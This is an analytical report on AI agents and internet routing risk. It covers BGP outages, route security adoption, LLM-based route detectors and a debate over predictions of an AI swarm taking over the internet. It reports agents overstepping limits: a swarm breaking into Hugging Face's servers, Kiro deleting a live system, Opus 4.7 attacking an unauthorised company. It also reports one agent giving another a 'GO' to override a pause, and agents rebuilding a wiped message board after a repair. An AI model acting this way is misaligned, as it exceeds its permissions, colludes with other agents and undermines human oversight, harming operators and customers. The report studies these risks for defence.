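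An outsider may struggle to tell a deliberate attack from a test that has gone wrong. In its first announcement, Hugging Face described an attacker, discussed which kind of model the attacker might have used and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. A carrier under attack by agents might be equally unsure whether it was facing a hostile state or a careless company. The difference matters because a careless company will switch its agents off when contacted.

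### Agents with permission

An AI system doesn't need to break into a network if the operator gives it control. Telecoms companies already automate some of the work of running their networks. TM Forum, an industry body, grades this automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. Several large carriers are aiming for level 4, where software makes most decisions within limits set by people.

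In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes. The tool had chosen to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon said the fault affected a single cost-tracking service in one region. It called the incident a user error, saying that Kiro normally requests authorisation before acting and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than they should have had. Afterwards it required a second person to review such access.

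This dispute resembles the one over Hugging Face, in which one side blamed the AI and the other blamed the people who set its limits. Customers lost the service whichever side was right. The outage was limited because of what the tool happened to be working on. If the same permissions had covered a system that many other services depended on, the same decision would have done far more harm.

The testing incidents also contain a warning for operators who plan to have a person approve agents' actions. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. If several agents manage a network together, approvals are useful only if they come from a person and the agents can't give them to one another.

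Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly assumed that the real company was a permitted target because it could reach the company from the test network. An agent on a carrier's staff network might likewise assume that it may attack any router it can reach. Telling it which routers to leave alone may help, since Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But making those routers unreachable would be safer.

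Human review worked at AISI, where a volunteer who had time to look at the malicious code rejected it. But an engineer who approves hundreds of an agent's routine changes a week, nearly all of them correct, may not look closely at an incorrect one.

### Seven hundred agents and one company

None of the organisations involved in these incidents reported any effect on routing between networks. The agents broke into servers, took data, filled in forms and wrote code. The closest they came to disrupting a network was disabling individual services.

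OpenAI's outage on 4 July is probably the most instructive of these. Many agents used an internal service so heavily that it stopped working, and OpenAI finished rebuilding it on 8 July. Nothing suggests that the agents meant to disable it. They relied on the service themselves for messages and internet access, so an agent's need for working routes may not keep it from breaking them by accident. On the scale of reach and duration, the outage affected part of one company and lasted for days.

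The number of agents is a poor guide to the size of the effect, which in these three cases depended mainly on what systems the agents could reach and who else relied on those systems. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but the damage stayed mostly within that company. Mythos 5, working alone, got its code to run on 15 systems, most of which belonged to owners unknown to it. Kiro, a single tool with too many permissions, took down a service for 13 hours.

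Being in a group helped the agents get into Hugging Face, because they shared what they found. But a single agent with permission to change a large carrier's routers would start with more potential reach than the whole group on OpenAI's message board had.

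## What past routing failures show

An AI system that could reconfigure a carrier's routers could cause as much disruption as the engineers who do that job today. Those engineers have caused some very large outages by mistake, which show how far a fault travels through the real internet and how long people take to end it. The table covers seven well-documented failures, none known to involve AI. Only the one at Orange España was an attack. The details come mainly from the operators and address registries involved and, for Rogers, from a report for the Canadian telecoms regulator.

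| Failure | Cause | Reach | Duration | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS7007, 1997 | A US provider's router announced other networks' addresses as its own. | Providers around the world | 45 minutes at the source, up to 7½ hours elsewhere | The provider unplugged its equipment, and other carriers slowly cleared the bad routes |
| TTNet, 2004 | A Turkish carrier announced over 100,000 routes that it should not have. | Tens of thousands of networks | 43 minutes for the main burst, with bad routes all day | The burst ended, and operators reopened connections that had shut down |
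| Pakistan and YouTube, 2008 | A national block on YouTube spread abroad. | YouTube traffic worldwide, amount unknown | 2 hours 14 minutes | The Pakistani carrier's provider withdrew the routes |
| RIPE NCC and Duke University, 2010 | A valid research announcement set off a software fault in some routers. | Up to 1.4% of prefixes unstable | About 30 minutes | RIPE NCC withdrew the announcement |
| Facebook, 2021 | Maintenance commands cut the links between the company's data centres. | All of the company's services | About 6 hours | Staff entered a data centre and reversed the change |
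| Rogers, 2022 | Staff deleted a filter during an upgrade, and the central routers crashed. | Over 12 million customers | 26 hours | Staff travelled to the routers, found the cause and restored service in stages |
| Orange España, 2024 | An intruder with a stolen login altered the company's registry records. | About half of the network's traffic | Under 4 hours | Engineers regained the account and corrected the records |

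### Faults that spread around the world

The AS7007 incident is named after the number of a network run by MAI, an American provider. Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, told fellow engineers that a customer had sent MAI 23,000 routes and that MAI had no filter to stop them. He couldn't explain why the router then announced them as MAI's own, and wrote, "I'm not sure that I could duplicate the event if I tried."

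Removing the source of a false route doesn't always end the disruption. An alarm alerted MAI's staff within 15 minutes, and half an hour later they unplugged everything. Ten minutes after that, the carrier Sprint phoned to say it was still seeing the routes, although the router no longer had power. *7007* (Freedman, 1997) describes how Freedman's company, which had lost contact with the rest of the internet, cleared the bad routes from its routers only for them to come back from three large carriers. The last bad routes remained until about 7 pm, nearly seven hours after MAI had disconnected itself.

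TTNet's routes spread faster than anyone could have reacted. Popescu, Premore and Underwood (2005), in *The Anatomy of a Leak*, timed them using about 100 connections to networks on six continents. A third of those networks had accepted the bad routes within ten seconds, and the routes were all over the internet within thirty. Engineers usually call the incident a leak, but TTNet was claiming other networks' addresses as its own, which makes it an accidental hijack. (There is no public evidence of malice, as BTW Media notes in a later analysis.)

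A safeguard caused part of the disruption. Many routers close a connection when a neighbour sends far more routes than expected, and an engineer may then have to reopen it. The incident happened on 24 December. A network operator wrote that day that hundreds of operations centres had to restore connections, and that holiday staffing added several hours to the work (ren, 2004, *Route analysis from today's AS9121 incident*).

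In 2008 Pakistan Telecom announced a route meant to block YouTube inside Pakistan, but its provider, PCCW Global, passed the route on to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* shows that the route had fully spread within two minutes. YouTube took 80 minutes to respond with its own announcements, which won back part of the traffic. The hijack ended when PCCW withdrew the route. RIPE NCC's monitors record routes, not traffic, so RIPE NCC couldn't say how many sites had their YouTube traffic diverted.

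Routers already pass on a false route within seconds or minutes, whoever sent it, so an AI attacker's speed would make little difference to how fast the route spreads. Repair depends much more on how quickly people act.

### A valid announcement that disrupted live routers

In 2010, researchers at Duke University were designing a more secure version of BGP and wanted to know whether the internet's existing routers could handle it. They had no network or addresses of their own, so they asked RIPE NCC to make a test BGP announcement for them.

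In the registry's account, *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, Romijn writes that staff checked Duke's changes to the routing software for security and protocol problems. They also sent the announcement through a second copy of the same program, which should have caught any breach of the standard before it reached the internet. The announcement complied with the standard. RIPE NCC announced one prefix to the internet at 08:41 UTC on Friday 27 August.

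Some Cisco routers had a software fault that corrupted an experimental route announcement when passing it on. Neighbouring routers detected the error and dropped their connections to the Cisco routers. Because each connection carries routes to many destinations, networks with no part in the experiment became harder to reach.

Routing changes rose to as much as 20 times the normal level. At the peak, almost 4,500 prefixes were unstable, about nine times as many as usual. Romijn estimates that an extra 0.5% of all prefixes became unreachable for a time. A monitor in Vienna recorded far more changes than those elsewhere. None of the highest-level domain name servers had problems. Two of the seven servers for French web addresses became almost unreachable, but the other five worked normally, so users would have noticed a delay at most.

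These figures describe routes, and it is hard to tell from them how many people lost service. One reader of Romijn's article reported that traffic fell by 10 to 20% at large exchange points in London and Amsterdam. Someone apparently from RIPE NCC replied, confirming a noticeable fall in Amsterdam but attributing most of it to a single operator, whose traffic might have stopped or taken another path.

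RIPE NCC withdrew the announcement after 27 minutes, and most prefixes were back to normal about 20 minutes later. According to Romijn, the withdrawal was on schedule, and the staff did not learn of the trouble until shortly afterwards. If they had planned to run the experiment all day, it would probably have continued until complaints reached them. Cisco published a warning within hours, calling the announcement "not malicious", and has since fixed the fault.

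Engineers disagreed about who was to blame. One expert, quoted in Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010), said the days of academics "playing with a live network" were more or less over. Most of the engineers who commented on Romijn's article blamed Cisco instead, and one argued that a system as complex as the internet can only be tested live. RIPE NCC accepted some of the criticism and said in *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) that it would announce any future experiments of this kind in advance.

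The checks had failed because, as BTW Media points out, a second copy of one routing program can't show how every other router on the internet will behave. Any closed test of an AI system that manages routers has the same problem. An agent's change could follow every rule and work perfectly on a practice network, yet cause trouble in equipment that its operator doesn't own and has never seen. Real networks can therefore be more fragile than a test suggests, although most doubts about sandbox results are that they overstate this fragility.

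Although the fault was in equipment from one of the world's biggest router makers, more than 98% of prefixes stayed stable. This is only one case, though, and nobody knows how many similar faults remain. A different one might affect more routers.

### Engineers shut out of their own networks

The faults at Facebook and Rogers probably affected more people than most of the faults that spread, even though they did not break other networks' routers. They also took a long time to repair because the engineers relied on the network they were trying to fix.

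At Facebook, routine maintenance commands changed the settings of the routers that carry traffic between data centres. Richard (2022), an engineer at Facebook's owner, Meta, says in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the failure spread to the company's internal tools as well as its public services. According to a secondary account, Engineering Playbook's *Facebook 2021*, engineers had to get into a data centre in person to undo the change.

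Much more is public about the Rogers outage. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) explains that the company was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade when its staff deleted a filter while tidying up router settings. Routing information flooded the central routers, which had no limit on how much they accepted, and they crashed within minutes. Mobile phones, home internet, card payments and emergency calls all depended on those routers.

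Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk. Because the first five phases went well, the company's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth to "Low", so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or get higher-level approval. A carrier that lets an AI agent change its routers could easily repeat this mistake. A run of successes is evidence that the agent can handle routine changes, but it doesn't show much about how the agent will handle the first unusual one.

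The repair was slow mainly because Rogers' staff couldn't reach the routers or, at first, each other. The system for managing the equipment ran over the network that had failed, and the staff's phones and internet connections were also from Rogers. The company had to send people to remote sites and give staff SIM cards from other mobile operators so they could talk to each other. Its engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and without the routers' error logs the engineers couldn't tell which one to reverse. An AI agent might make the cause harder to identify, because it can make many more changes in a night than people can.

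The SIM cards worked because other companies' networks were still running. If every carrier in Canada had failed at once, Rogers would have had no working network to borrow. This is one reason to suspect that, among the most widespread outages, those with greater reach might also last longer. Vermeer and the Lancaster team both raised this concern in theory, and Rogers' experience is the best small-scale evidence that it was justified.

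### How common large incidents are

Besides the seven famous failures over 27 years, routing goes wrong all the time, usually without much effect. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against internet attacks, counts incidents each quarter. It calls an incident "global" if it passes certain thresholds for the number of prefixes and networks affected and for how far the false routes spread.

| Quarter | Global route leaks | Global hijacks |
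|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 10 | 4 |
| July to September 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| January to March 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| April to June 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| July to September 2026 | 11 | 1 |

The 2025 figures come from Qrator Labs' *Q2 2025 DDoS, bots and BGP incidents statistics and overview* and the company's report for the following quarter. The total of 14 for April to June 2025 was a record at the time. The figures for the latest quarter come from a company called CURATOR, as reported in the Russian news article *Интернет лихорадит* (Antipov, 2026). CURATOR uses the same categories but may count incidents differently. If the figures are comparable, the first nine months of 2026 had 25 global leaks and two global hijacks, or about one incident every ten days.

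Most route leaks do not spread globally. Qrator Labs' *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) reports that an average of 1,913 networks leaked routes each month, and its *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) reports an average of 1,996. Only 14 leaks in those six months were global. An AI system that made a typical routing mistake would therefore be unlikely to cause a large incident, unless it was working for a network whose neighbours pass on nearly every route it announces.

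Hijacks are becoming less common. The average number of networks involved in them each month fell from 8,587 in 2025 to 6,047 in the second quarter of 2026. Qrator Labs attributes the drop to wider use of signed records. The number of networks that leak routes has barely changed.

A "global" incident isn't necessarily a large outage. The thresholds concern routes, and many diverted routes still deliver the data, only more slowly.

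### Why most of the outages ended within hours

Six of the seven failures in the first table began as accidents, counting the Pakistani case, in which nobody intended the block to spread. Whoever triggered each failure had access that an ordinary outsider lacks. The engineers had it through their jobs, and the intruder at Orange España had stolen it. None of them needed many attempts, and the accidents took no skill. Access therefore seems to have mattered far more than skill or the number of attempts, which fits Vermeer's view that access is the main obstacle to disrupting routing.

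The proportion means little because famous failures aren't a random sample. Companies have more reason to publish a detailed account of a widely noticed accident than of an unnoticed attack.

In six of the seven cases, most service was back the same day. The exception was Rogers, which took 26 hours. Recovery was quick partly because a large outage is obvious, so work on it starts quickly, and partly because somebody could undo the cause of each failure in one or two places. Once the false routes were gone, routers elsewhere returned to the correct paths automatically, so nobody had to fix each of the tens of thousands of networks that TTNet had disrupted.

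It also helped that nearly everyone wanted the fault to end, including the people who had caused it. Bono's staff cut their own company off from the internet to protect other networks, and three organisations that called him about the problem offered to help. If the responsible company is slow to respond, its provider can act instead, as PCCW did.

How far an outage spread was a poor guide to how long it lasted. TTNet's routes spread worldwide, but the main burst lasted 43 minutes. Rogers' fault stayed within one company and lasted more than a day. Most engineers dealing with TTNet's routes had working phones and access to their own routers, while those at Rogers had neither. A carrier that plans to use AI agents therefore has reason to keep a way into its routers that doesn't depend on the network the agents control.

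### A failure that nobody could simply withdraw

In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage did not affect routing, but it shows what happens when a fault is harder to reverse.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Reversing a routing fault that quickly would probably have ended most of the disruption within hours. But many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Six days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online, though some businesses had struggled for most of that week.

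This too was an accident by a company with privileged access, but the faulty update left the machines themselves unable to work. A false route affects the directions that routers follow and leaves the machines at either end unharmed. The update also reached organisations with nothing in common except a supplier, so switching to a different internet provider would not have helped them.

For someone worried about outages that last for days, a mistake by a widely used supplier is therefore a more plausible cause than a routing fault. The two types of failure can overlap, as the 2010 fault in one maker's routers showed, but most of that damage disappeared when the announcement did. A fault that left routers unable to restart would have been closer to CrowdStrike's, and none of the seven failures was of that kind. (Rogers' routers crashed, but engineers could bring them back once they had found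 the cause.)

### When the disruption is deliberate

Orange España is the only incident in the first table that was clearly an attempt to cause an outage. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) traces the first changes to the carrier's records to 09:28 UTC on 3 January. The changes had only minor effects for nearly five hours, until traffic fell sharply at about 14:20. The Record, citing Cloudflare, reported a 50% drop.

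The outage ended just before 18:00, after Orange's engineers had regained access to the account and begun correcting the records. RIPE NCC, which ran the account system, said it had restored access to the legitimate holder. This shut the intruder out of the account, the only access the attack is known to have relied on. The clean-up took five more days but caused no further loss of traffic. RIPE NCC later made two-factor authentication mandatory for all users, as Holen (2024) announced in *RIPE NCC Access Security Investigation Report Published*.

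The one deliberate outage lasted about as long as the accidents, but a single case doesn't show how long deliberate outages usually last. The intruder apparently had no second way in, or didn't use it.

Other attackers have been more persistent. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a series of hijacks that ran from 10 June to 14 October 2026, with a 12-day break in July. The attackers began with 13 prefixes belonging to China's three big carriers. They made the false announcements in bursts, half of which lasted less than six minutes. When the hijacks resumed on 19 July, the attackers used a different technique and hijacked far more prefixes. A snapshot on 1 August showed 1,294 affected prefixes. The number later settled at 225, then fell to 76 before the campaign stopped.

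The change of technique also misled the analyst who reconstructed the campaign from public records. At first he searched only for the original technique, so he thought the campaign had ended on 7 July.

The known effects are modest for a campaign of that length. Public archives show which false routes spread, but not whether anyone lost service or had their data read. Qrator Labs recorded no global hijacks in that quarter, so the early bursts evidently fell below its threshold too.

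In late August 2026, a different hijack lasted about 33 hours. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident*, a statement by the victim, the attacker diverted traffic meant for Softaculous, a maker of web-hosting software, and delivered a malicious update to its customers. Antipov reports that the update reached a small number of installations. An outage would have defeated the attacker's purpose by preventing customers from downloading the update.

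These three cases suggest that a deliberate disruption can be large or long-lasting, but that it is hard to achieve both. The attack on Orange España was obvious and ended the same day. The longer hijacks had no such obvious effects, which probably helps explain why they lasted. But three cases are a very small sample, and none of the attackers is known to have had both the aim of causing a large outage and the resources to maintain one.

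### Accidents don't respond to repair

The main weakness of this record is that accidents don't change in response to repairs. Once MAI unplugged its router, the router stayed disconnected. The Rogers engineers had a hard time finding the cause of their outage, but it stayed the same while they looked. A determined adversary could watch the repair and respond to it, so engineers might have to fix the network several times while also trying to identify the intruder.

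The adversary would also face difficulties, since repeated attempts are easier to trace and other networks can refuse to accept anything from the source. The hijackers in the Chinese case adapted at least once, but their campaign was shrinking well before it stopped. Past accidents are a reasonable guide to the first hours of a deliberate outage, when engineers are looking for the cause and trying to remove it, but not to whether the outage would then end.

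An outage caused by an AI agent could also fall somewhere between an accident and an attack. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board after a repair wiped the first one, which undid part of the repair's effect although they weren't trying to cause an outage. If an agent broke a carrier's network while pursuing some goal of its own, and the engineers' fix got in the way of that goal, the agent might make the same change again. The people who caused the earlier accidents didn't do that, so an outage caused by an AI system could last longer than those accidents suggest, even if nobody meant any harm.

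## How well routing faults are detected and repaired

False routes can spread worldwide within seconds, so only automatic checks on routers can stop them in time. Engineers can shorten an outage by finding and removing a false route afterwards, but they can't prevent it. The automatic checks improved a great deal in 2026, mainly against hijacks. There is much less evidence that people have become faster at repairing the faults that get through.

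### Signed records and the networks that act on them

Route origin validation works only if prefix holders publish signed records and other networks reject announcements that contradict them. A router that runs this check labels each route valid, invalid or "not found", meaning no record covers it.

In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide were valid, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), which counts slightly different things, reports that 70.3% of all routed prefixes were valid by late September, up from 54.0% a year earlier. IPinfo's figure had risen by only three or four percentage points in each of the two years before that.

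Much of the jump came from China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0%. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network-monitoring company Kentik, attributes the rise to China's national registry, which began publishing records for the country's big providers in April. Outside China the share rose by 5.2 percentage points, slightly less than the year before, so growth will probably slow again.

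Far fewer networks reject invalid routes. In February, APNIC found rejection at only 26.6% of the vantage points it measures from. The figure was 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific. Operators put off rejecting invalid routes because it is riskier than signing records. If a record is wrong, a router that rejects invalid routes can drop a customer's legitimate traffic.

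Wrong records are common. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces more than 96% of invalid IPv4 prefixes to misconfigurations. Kentik reports that one such mistake cut off North Korea's tiny internet. An AI agent maintaining an operator's records could make the same mistake, and every network that rejects invalid routes would then help cut that operator off.

Most invalid routes don't travel widely, even though they are rejected at only about a quarter of vantage points. IPinfo found that a typical valid prefix is visible to 596 of the routers that feed the public monitors, while a typical invalid one is visible to two. This is probably because large carriers do much of the rejecting, which also protects the networks behind them. Some invalid routes may also be stray announcements that would never have gone far. Kentik more cautiously says that invalid routes rarely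 reach more than a third of the internet, though losing a third would still be serious for the victim.

To test where data actually goes, Tian, Li and colleagues (*Beyond the Next Hop*, 2026) sent 169.5 million probes from 1,811 networks between April and July 2026. The probes targeted IPv6 prefixes that had an invalid announcement. If an acceptable route to the same addresses also existed, fewer than 10% of probes headed only towards the invalid source. Without an alternative, about a quarter did. The study chose invalid routes that were visible at three or more public collectors, so the check seems to keep most traffic from being misdirected even when a bad route has spread somewhat.

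Prefixes without a record get no such protection. James Bensley wrote in a 2026 message to NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, that rejecting unsigned routes was still years away because more than 95% of prefixes would need a record first. Harmful hijacks have also continued despite wider signing, including one against Softaculous in August.

### Checking the rest of the path

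Origin validation checks only the network at the start of a path. If the invented Hollin Clinic leaked routes from one provider, Boreal, to its other provider, Castell, the route to Larkspur College would still start at Larkspur and pass the check. This probably helps explain why Qrator Labs found that hijacks declined while the number of networks leaking routes barely changed.

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a newer kind of signed record, is meant to catch leaks. Each network publishes a list of its providers, and other networks compare the paths they receive with these lists. Hollin would not be on Boreal's list, so Castell could see that the clinic should not have passed Boreal's routes upwards, and could reject them. If Castell didn't check, a network further along could still do so (APNIC, 2026).

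Publication of these lists is growing fast from a very low base. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 87 networks with a list at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) found 4,136 on 16 November 2026, about 5% of the 77,952 networks in APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026). The total had grown by about 90 in a week. At that pace, it would take almost 16 years for all the remaining networks to publish a list.

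But the count is a poor measure of protection, because a list from a major carrier gives far more protection than one from a network that nobody routes through. Zhang looked at 70 networks whose records declare no provider. Seven were large transit networks, each on paths to roughly 80% of the prefixes in the public routing table. Another 53 did not appear on any path in the table. Of the 15 networks most often listed as providers, only six had published their own lists.

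Publishing a list also has no effect until other networks check it. APNIC described the observed level of checking in July as low, partly because some router makers were still adding support. Path validation has therefore done little to limit leaks so far. In the meantime, networks have to rely on ordinary filtering, which can work. Chinese carriers had a reputation for large leaks in the 2010s, but Kentik knows of no major leak from them since China Telecom committed to better routing practices in late 2020.

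### From alarm to repair

Public route collectors are the main shared source of evidence for detecting faults that pass these checks. In May 2025, RIPE NCC's collectors alone had over 1,400 connections to other networks' routers, more than 300 of which supplied a full IPv4 table (Aben and de Kock, 2025, *Iberian peninsula power outage and RIS*). Monitoring software reads this data and raises an alarm when, for example, a prefix appears from a new network.

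The collectors record routes, so they can miss an outage that leaves the routes in place. Aben and de Kock found no unusual volume of routing updates that matched the Iberian blackout of April 2025, presumably because the core equipment had backup power. An alarm based on the number of updates would have missed the blackout.

Suppose Larkspur's network engineer gets an alarm that Quarry Telecom is announcing the college's prefix. She first has to find out whether a colleague arranged it, because organisations sometimes have another network announce their addresses. If nobody did, she compares data from collectors in several places to see how far the route has spread and which networks passed it on. Then she contacts Quarry. If Quarry doesn't answer, she tries its provider, which can filter the announcement. Once the false route is gone, she checks the collectors again to make sure routers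 elsewhere have returned to the real one.

Operators at several internet providers interviewed for *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) said that the overwhelming majority of automated alerts need manual review and often turn out to require no action. Working out the motive behind a routing fault can take longer than finding its source. *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026), which summarises a Cloudflare analysis, advises engineers to assume a leak is accidental unless they have positive evidence of malice.

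Engineers often find each other through mailing lists. In July 2020, a Canadian engineer wrote to the NANOG list 23 minutes after a hijack had ended. The engineer reported that another network had hijacked some prefixes for 68 minutes, and asked whether anyone else had had the problem.

Few incidents have published times for each stage. The table compares that hijack with four of the failures described earlier, with all times measured from the start of the fault.

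| Incident | Noticed | Source or cause found | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS7007, 1997 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes at most | Up to 7½ hours |
| Pakistan and YouTube, 2008 | 80 minutes at most | Not known | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| RIPE NCC and Duke University, 2010 | Over 27 minutes (by RIPE NCC) | Within hours | About 30 minutes |
| Hijack reported to NANOG, 2020 | 92 minutes at most | 92 minutes at most | 68 minutes |
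| Rogers, 2022 | Not known | About 14 hours | 26 hours |

The slowest stage of detection and repair differs from case to case. In the AS7007 incident it was the clean-up at other networks, and at Rogers it was finding the cause. A faster alarm would hardly have helped Rogers, because millions of customers had lost service and the fault was already obvious. Early warning is more useful for faults that users don't notice right away. The hosting company xTom's *What Is BGP Route Leak Detection* (2026) warns that a leak can divert traffic for hours before anyone notices, which is plausible if the traffic still arrives, only more slowly.

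### Language models that look for bad routes

Researchers have tried to speed up the first stages with AI. Two recent detectors use language models, and both did well in tests on past incidents.

*From Topology to Behavioral Semantics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presented the first of them, BGPShield. The system writes a description of each network, including its owner, country, size and neighbours. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that networks that behave alike get similar numbers. When a route changes, the system compares the networks on the old path with those on the new one and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This is meant to catch cases such as a route that used to cross two global carriers and now crosses a small company, even if that company is new to the system.

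Zhao and colleagues tested BGPShield on 16 datasets from publicly reported incidents between 2008 and 2025, with 1.3 billion route changes in total. BGPShield detected every verified incident, and on average fewer than 5% of its alarms were false. BEAM, an earlier machine-learning detector, detected 81% of them.

Sixteen is a small number. If each set counts as one trial, a detector that really catches only 83% of incidents would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The language models might also have read about the older incidents during training. (Three of the incidents happened after the models' release, which rules this out for those three.)

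Liu and colleagues showed in August 2026 that BEAM detected a much smaller share of routing faults in a larger test. They had language models search 13 operator mailing lists, covering more than three decades, for reports of faults. The models found 244 candidates, and two human experts confirmed 232 of them. BEAM detected about 58% of these new incidents, whereas its developers had reported that it detected all 18 in their own test. BGPShield's detection rate might drop similarly in a larger test.

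Liu and colleagues then built their own detector, RouteLLM, by training a small, freely downloadable language model on routing data. For each announcement, the system also looks up what was known at the time about the prefix and the networks involved. They trained it on 170 incidents and tested it on 79 others, and repeated this with five random divisions of the data. RouteLLM judged 87% of events correctly, compared with 56% for BEAM. The difference is 31 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 55%. RouteLLM missed 12% of real incidents and raised false alarms on 7% of harmless events, compared with 41% and 21% for BEAM.

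The results for individual BGP messages are harder to interpret. The test had about 1,000 normal messages for every abnormal one, and RouteLLM wrongly flagged 2.15% of the normal ones. That would be about 23 false flags for each abnormal message it caught, so only about 4% of its flags would be right, but the paper reports 90%. The two figures can't both describe the same set of messages, so one was presumably calculated differently. An operator would need to know which figure applies, because a detector would be useful if 10% of its flags were wrong but a nuisance if 96% were.

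General-purpose models without special training did worse than BEAM. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each recognised about 39% of the incidents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised about 43%. All three are well behind current models, so these results are weak evidence about what AI could do for a network operator today.

The test is also limited because the mailing lists contain only faults that an engineer noticed and reported, and a detector would be most useful for the faults that people miss. Neither paper's detection rate measures how many minutes of disruption an operator would have avoided.

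### A detector meets another network

*Would You Have Noticed?* (2026) comes closer to real use. Shadi Motaali of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid published it in November on RIPE Labs, a RIPE NCC website. The project built a detector on data from the RIPE NCC's public collectors and tried it on the Iberian blackout, then in a blind test with a network's operations team. (In a blind test, whoever makes the judgement doesn't know the right answer beforehand.) The detector worked within one network but not across networks of different shapes.

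The failure isn't surprising, because Larkspur has one provider and one prefix, so almost any change in its routes is worth investigating, while a carrier with hundreds of neighbours sees changes all day. Learning what is normal for one of these networks teaches a detector little about the other, so someone would have to adjust it for each network, or at least for each type.

AI attackers had the same problem in the cyber ranges, where success on one simulated network didn't carry over to another. Doubts about whether a sandbox result would carry over to a live carrier also apply to a defensive tool's high score on old incidents. The blind test is more informative here than either paper because network operators helped judge the result. But it is one project, and its team is still asking operators for help.

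### Faster defence against faster attack

AI may help an attacker get into a network faster, but a router's automatic check works just as fast whether a bad route comes from an AI system or an engineer's mistake. The decline in hijacks suggests that, for now, origin validation is outweighing any help AI has given attackers. The gains are uneven, since a victim in a region where few carriers reject invalid routes depends more on somebody noticing the hijack.

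AI could help defenders most with diagnosis. Hugging Face's staff used a language model to do days of analysis in hours. A tool that quickly identified which of the night's changes to reverse might have saved Rogers much of its 14 hours, provided it ran somewhere the outage hadn't reached. Even a very capable model might have been unable to diagnose the fault without the routers' error logs.

Contact between companies is harder to speed up. Larkspur's engineer could have a correct diagnosis within a minute and still have to wait for someone at Quarry to pick up the phone. An AI system could write to Quarry's provider for her, but the provider would be unwise to block a customer's routes because of an automated message from a stranger. During the TTNet incident, the holiday alone added hours to the repairs.

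Operators could avoid the wait by letting a detector block routes on its own. Suppose a carrier sees 100 unusual but harmless route changes a day. At RouteLLM's false alarm rate, automatic blocking would wrongly reject about seven of them, and each could cut somebody off. Seven false alarms a day are much easier for an engineer to tolerate than seven wrongful blocks are for customers. The detectors would have to become considerably more accurate on unfamiliar networks before their speed justified automatic blocking.

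None of this would have helped Facebook or Rogers much, because other networks could not have prevented their outages by rejecting a false route. If an AI system controlling a carrier's routers caused a similar outage, the only defences would be the carrier's own limits on what the system may change and its engineers' ability to regain access to the routers.

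## What experts predict and why they disagree

The predictions about AI and the internet that drew the most attention in 2026 were about AI agents hacking computers rather than disrupting internet routing. Amodei's warning started the argument. Most of his critics accept that AI agents can hack, but doubt that agents could break into enough different systems, find enough computing power to keep running, or stay on those systems once people began removing them.

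### Amodei's argument

Amodei admits that the attack on Hugging Face did minimal damage, but he thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He also believes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. He therefore fears that in six to twelve months' time, agents like these could use a botnet to seize "the entire internet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to catch up.

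The argument seems to rest on the idea that the agents did little damage because they weren't capable enough. That is only part of the explanation. The agents were trying to get information from Hugging Face's servers and had no reason to damage them. More capable agents with the same goal might have finished sooner and done no more harm.

The essay also gives few of the steps by which a more capable swarm would capture the internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's NCSC, called it "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, called the leap from hacking everything to controlling everything magical thinking. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called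 the idea "far-fetched" and told Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality.

These critics show that Amodei hasn't made his case, but they don't show that he is wrong. He may have had good reason to leave steps out, since a detailed account could help attackers. But saying how many computers he had in mind, and how long the swarm would control them, would not have helped attackers.

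The forecast is hard to check because Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, not that one would happen. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, he could reply that agents had the ability and didn't use it, or that companies had slowed down as he asked.

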